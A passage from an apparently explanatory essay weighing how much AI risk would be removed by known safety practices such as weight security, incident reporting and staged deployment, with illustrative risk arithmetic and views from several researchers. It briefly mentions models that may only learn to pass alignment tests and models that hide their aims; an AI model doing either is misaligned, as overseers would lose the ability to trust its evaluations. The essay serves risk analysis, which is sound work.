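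Greenblatt expects methods that work on current models to fail on AI that is vastly more capable than people, which might arrive quickly once AI systems automate AI research. The main hope is that earlier AI systems will help improve the methods in time. On this view, known practices matter mostly for how much time they preserve for this work. Greenblatt thinks the most capable attackers could easily steal models from AI companies today, and that it is unclear whether either the United States or China can get a meaningful lead without much better security. If a rival steals a developer's model, the developer may lose the months it planned to spend on alignment.

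Political will also affects the estimates. Greenblatt thinks the United States and China could verify and enforce a deal to slow AI development, for example by each destroying a large part of its computing power, but does not expect them to have the will. If so, the obstacle would be adoption, although such deals are much less developed than incident reports or access controls.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a related argument without putting a figure on the overall risk. He distinguishes three factors in developing advanced AI safely: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Incident reports and outside access mainly improve risk evaluation. Staged deployment can be a form of restraint, and weight security supports restraint by keeping a model from people who would not exercise it. The four practices can give researchers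 more time and better information, but none of them makes a model aligned.

This adds another interaction. In Case 1, suppose researchers have a 30% chance of solving alignment in time, whether or not developers adopt the practices. Without adoption, the risk is:

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 8% = 16.4%

With adoption, it falls to 12%. But if adoption also buys enough time to raise the chance of solving alignment to 40%, the risk is:

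0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%

Adoption is then worth 5.4 points instead of 4.4. The extra point depends on developers using the delay for alignment, since it helps much less if they spend it preparing a more capable model.

Restraint also depends on what others do. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds it first and 60% if its rival does, but 10% if neither rushes. A country that wants to lower the risk has a reason to rush if its rival is rushing anyway, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Two countries might therefore both hold back out of self-interest, if each expects the other to do so and both believe the danger is real.

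### Do developers' choices determine the risk?

Amodei thinks that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices" of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices could make those risks very small. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

This is persuasive for misuse, because a developer decides which safeguards to use and how thoroughly to test them. It is less clear for loss of control, which Amodei says depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. A developer could decide to hold a model back tomorrow, but understanding what happens inside it requires methods that researchers are still working out. So risk can depend heavily on developers' choices without depending mainly on whether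 they adopt known practices. Amodei also runs a company founded on the belief that a careful developer can lower the risk, which is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

Some outside experts see both neglected basics and unsolved scientific problems. In 2024, Tegan Maharaj, one of the graders for the Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index, told Time that some companies were "not even doing the basics". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the same panel, said that none of the industry's safety work provided a quantitative guarantee of safety, and doubted that the current approach to AI ever could. Several companies have since adopted more of the basics, but still no developer can offer such a guarantee.

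Others think that known practices barely matter unless someone solves alignment. If Collman and colleagues are right that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, securing model weights mostly affects who causes it. As an invented example, the risk might be 90% without known practices such as weight security and incident reporting, and 88% with them.

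The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the decision to build superintelligence has already been made. Collman and colleagues themselves want developers to stop when the risks exceed the benefits. To stop, developers and governments would need evidence that a model is dangerous, a way to check that other companies have stopped too, and enough security to keep the model from anyone who would continue. The known practices would help with all three, so they would be very useful if the world were willing to stop, even though they would achieve little on their own, as in Case 2.

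### Nobody has measured the share

No study has measured how much AI risk comes from unadopted practices. The closest evidence is a survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts thought that pragmatic efforts would remove a good part of the risk. But the survey did not separate known practices from new research.

The risk from misalignment is at least as hard to measure. Cotra points out that companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. Without a good estimate of this risk, no one can calculate what share of the total comes from unadopted practices.

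Researchers could measure this better for small incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilds reported incidents so that people can run them again. Running each one many times with and without a particular safeguard would show how often that safeguard prevents the harm. This would take care, because 12 of the replications failed to reproduce the original incident, mostly for lack of detail about what led up to it. Fuller incident reports, a practice developers could adopt now, would also help with this. The results would still leave out successful thefts that nobody noticed and models that hid their aims, since researchers can rerun only reported incidents.
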